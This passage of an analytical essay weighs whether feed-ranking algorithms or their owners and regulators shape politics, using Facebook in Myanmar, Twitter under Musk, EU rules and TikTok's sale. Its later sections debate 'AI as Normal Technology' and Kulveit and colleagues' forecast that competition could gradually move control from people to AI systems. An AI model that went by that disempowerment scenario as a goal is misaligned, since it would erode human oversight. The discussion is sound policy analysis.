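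It is easier to judge Facebook's responsibility than to measure the effect of its ranking. The company could have acted, as it showed in 2018 when it banned Min Aung Hlaing and hired more moderators. It received repeated warnings between 2012 and 2017, including from activists who travelled to its California headquarters and told it that it risked contributing to genocide. Yet it did very little before the attacks. Meta admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough, although it declined to tell Amnesty International what it had done before 2017, citing lawsuits. Doing so little would be a serious failure even if ranking had added nothing to the violence. Harari's claim, however, is about what the algorithms did, so it depends on a measurement of ranking's effect, which is missing.

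Myanmar is also a difficult case for the institutional account, which tends to rely on governments to correct platforms. Myanmar's government had power over Facebook and temporarily blocked it after the riots in Mandalay. But by 2017 the institutions best placed to correct the feed did not want to. The military was running the propaganda, and the official page of Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's civilian leader, was posting graphic photographs of people allegedly killed by "extremist Bengali terrorists".

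### Twitter before and after Elon Musk

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 comes closer to the comparison of owners in the table. In the 2023 experiment, the platform's ranked feed contained more conservative posts than its chronological one. This tilt existed years before Musk owned the company, so he cannot have caused it. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study, which found that the ranked feed Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content.

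Musk may still have increased the tilt. The two studies measured different things, and between them the company changed its staff, rules and algorithm, while many users left and others joined. The comparison shows that Musk was not necessary for the tilt, but not how large it would have been without him.

Twitter's previous management knew about the tilt by October 2021, when the company released a study by its employees and outside academics. The study found that ranking amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the left in six of the seven countries examined. The company said it did not yet know why. There is no sign that its managers wanted this result. An objective that rewards engagement could have produced it if right-wing posts drew more reactions, but the study did not establish this.

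After the purchase, some changes followed the owner's wishes. In February 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that a post by President Joe Biden about the Super Bowl had been seen far more often than Musk's. According to its sources, Musk demanded a remedy, and engineers multiplied the score of his posts by 1,000. The boost was an exception to the algorithm's objective, which was to rank posts by the engagement they were likely to get. It came about five months before the experiment began, so the experiment's ranked feed may have reflected both the old objective and the new owner's preferences, in proportions that nobody outside the company can determine.

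The evidence that X boosted Musk's posts again in 2024 is weaker. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two Australian media researchers, found that engagement with his posts jumped in mid-July relative to that of other prominent accounts. But a gunman had just tried to kill Donald Trump, and Musk had endorsed Trump the same day, which would have drawn attention to his posts under any ranking.

The evidence is stronger for the other comparison, in which the objective changes but the owner stays the same. Musk owned X throughout the 2024 experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts up or down in people's feeds. People's feelings towards the other party changed in both directions. What a feed promotes therefore matters whoever owns it, and an owner can change what it promotes overnight. Both accounts have some support, but neither Musk nor the algorithm alone explains the whole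 history.

### Changes that governments have imposed

Governments have imposed changes on how feeds work and who owns them. The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates feeds, while a 2024 American law required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American operation or face a ban.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The first platforms have had to comply since August 2023. The law lets them keep the profiled feed as the default. It also doesn't regulate what the feed is optimised for, so a platform can comply by showing everyone in a country the videos that are most popular there. That feed would still favour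 videos that attract engagement, but it would select them for the public as a whole instead of for each person.

A court can overrule a company's choices about how its feed works. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but users had to look for it, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when reopened. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to remember each user's choice. The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, has moved more slowly on ranking. Its first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. In January 2026, the Commission extended its investigation of X to cover the risks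 of the platform's recommender systems.

None of this is evidence about what people believe or do. Chronological feeds had no detectable effect on established users' attitudes in the experiments on Facebook and X, and few people are likely to look for an option they have to choose themselves. The European rule can therefore protect choice while doing almost nothing about steering.

TikTok's American operation changed owners in January 2026, when ByteDance transferred it to a joint venture. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture, with Oracle and other investors holding the rest. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Within days, some users complained that the app was suppressing videos critical of the government, while the company blamed technical problems on a power failure at a data centre. Either explanation could account for a sudden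 drop in views, so comparing the weeks before and after the transfer cannot distinguish between them.

A better comparison would include a neighbouring country where ByteDance stayed in charge. Researchers could give automated accounts in the United States and Canada identical viewing habits and record what TikTok showed them:

effect of the transfer = (American feeds after − American feeds before) − (Canadian feeds after − Canadian feeds before)

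Subtracting the Canadian change removes anything that affected both countries equally, such as a worldwide app update, but not events that mattered more to Americans, such as their own elections. The comparison also couldn't separate the effects of new owners from those of new training data, though it could still show whether the transfer changed the political mix of the feed. If the mix stayed the same under new owners who kept the same objective, that would be evidence for studying ranking instead of ownership.

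### Whether institutions can correct a feed

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) present the strongest form of the institutional account in *AI as Normal Technology*. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the idea that technology determines its own future. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect people and organizations to stay in control even when AI is far more advanced, and expect controlling it to make up a growing share of human work.

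*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that four stages separate what AI can do from its effects on society. Developers build a model, then a product. Users then have to learn how to use it, and finally organizations and laws have to adapt. Every stage takes time and gives someone a chance to intervene. Improving the technology does not remove these limits, because most of them lie outside the technology.

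Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is better than the Internet Governance Project's remark that machines have an on-off switch. They acknowledge that a technology's effects can be unpredictable, and give social media as an example. They can therefore accept that nobody planned the flood of clickbait on YouTube, or what happened with the peace stickers in Myanmar, and still maintain that people could have corrected both.

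But feeds have already passed through all four stages. Billions of people know how to use them, and parties, newspapers and advertisers have reorganized their work around them. A company can now change a weight in the ranking and reach all its users within days, so slow adoption no longer protects anyone. That speed also helps the company correct problems, as when Facebook made its 63 emergency changes around the 2020 election. Other people have far fewer ways to force a change. Rohingya users reported posts for years without effect, and in the Dutch case it took a lawsuit to get a setting that stayed where users had put it.

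*The Digital Gorilla* raises a related objection, citing research showing that regulation concentrates on the deployment and operation of AI systems, by which time design decisions have already had effects that are hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend concentrating on deployment, because that is where benefits and harms occur. The X experiment gives the objection some support, because if people keep following the activists a feed introduced them to, a regulator who corrects the ranking later will not undo all of its effects.

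Narayanan and Kapoor present their view of AI as "normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. A failure to control feeds would not refute the claim that people should control them. Only the claim that people are able to control them can be tested. The examples from YouTube, Facebook and Amsterdam support that claim, but mostly for people who already held power over the platform or could win a court case against it.

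To correct a harm, institutions need to know who caused it. According to a summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast social media with aviation and self-driving cars, where market incentives can favour safety because it is clear who caused a harm and who is liable for it. After a plane crash, investigators can examine the wreckage, and the airline loses passengers. But no one can identify the victims of a feed that makes a country slightly more hostile, and the company may even gain viewing time. The shortage of measurements that hampers researchers is therefore also one reason institutions fail to correct feeds.

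Governments also have to want to act and know what to do. The Internet Governance Project concedes that policymakers have imperfect knowledge, biases and interests of their own. A follow-up to the original essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues for resilience, or spreading defences across society instead of relying on a single chokepoint. It warns that policymakers must "get their act together" and invest in resilience, or they will have to adopt harsher and less effective measures. The institutional account is most convincing when it claims only that institutions can correct these systems if they have the information, the power and the will.

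### Whether competition removes the choice

Kulveit and colleagues reply that being able to intervene may not help if intervening means losing to competitors. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions will be slower and more expensive than a rival that hands them to AI. Those who resist this pressure will eventually lose out to those who don't. This can happen without any machine seeking power, even if each manager follows sensible incentives. The advice to "always look for the human(s) behind the machine" would then lead to people whose only alternative was to go out of business.

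The second step of the argument is that economies, cultures and states now serve people partly because people vote and shop, and partly because these systems need human work. A government that needs citizens to pay taxes and soldiers to obey has a reason to keep both reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to states funded by oil, which can give their citizens less attention. If people were no longer needed, their votes and purchases would also carry less weight, and they would find it harder to reverse the process.

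For feeds, much depends on whether the cost of restraint happens once or keeps growing. When the Prosocial Ranking Challenge promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones, people spent about 7% less time on Facebook. A company that lost 7% of its viewing time once would be poorer but could continue with the new ranking indefinitely. Now suppose instead that its users drifted to a less scrupulous rival at 2% a month. After three years, it would have

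0.98³⁶ ≈ 48%

of its audience left, and its shareholders would probably have replaced the managers long before. The Challenge cannot show which of these would happen, because an experiment of that size gave rivals no reason to respond.

The available evidence suggests that owners still have room to choose. YouTube stopped ranking by clicks, and Facebook adopted emergency measures that made some popular material less visible. Musk had his own posts promoted for reasons that had little to do with profit, and kept control of X after many advertisers left. Large platforms are partly sheltered from competition because people stay where their friends are. This protects owners whether they want to improve a feed or abuse it.

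Competition seems to put more pressure on those who publish through feeds than on the companies that run them. European parties complained in 2018 that Facebook's new ranking had pushed them towards negative messages, and a party that refused could expect to reach fewer voters than its rivals. YouTube uploaders faced a similar choice when misleading thumbnails won clicks. These users felt unable to choose otherwise, but either company could have removed the pressure on all of them by changing its algorithm's objective, as YouTube eventually did.

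Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a forecast, with early signs in the present, so it cannot serve as evidence that feeds already control society. They write that economies, cultures and states are today "fairly aligned" with what people want. They note that wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of American output for over a century, and that consumer spending accounts for about 70%. In their view, individual people still guide most economic activity, and only a small number of choices have passed to algorithms for recommending products, trading and logistics. They also believe intervention is still possible.

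The forecast may still be right, and Kulveit and colleagues propose checking it over time by tracking two measures. One is the share of output that goes to AI rather than to labour or other capital, and the other is the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. For feeds, the strongest evidence would be a failed correction, in which a platform adopts a ranking that its managers and users prefer, loses its audience to competitors month after month, and then has to restore the old ranking or close.

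They also warn that if a state takes charge of what people see in order to protect them from AI, it gains power over how they understand the world, including how they judge the state. TikTok's transfer carries a mild version of this risk, because a government that can decide who may own a feed can favour owners who please it. In Myanmar, where the military was behind much of the propaganda, giving the state more control over Facebook would not have protected the Rohingya.
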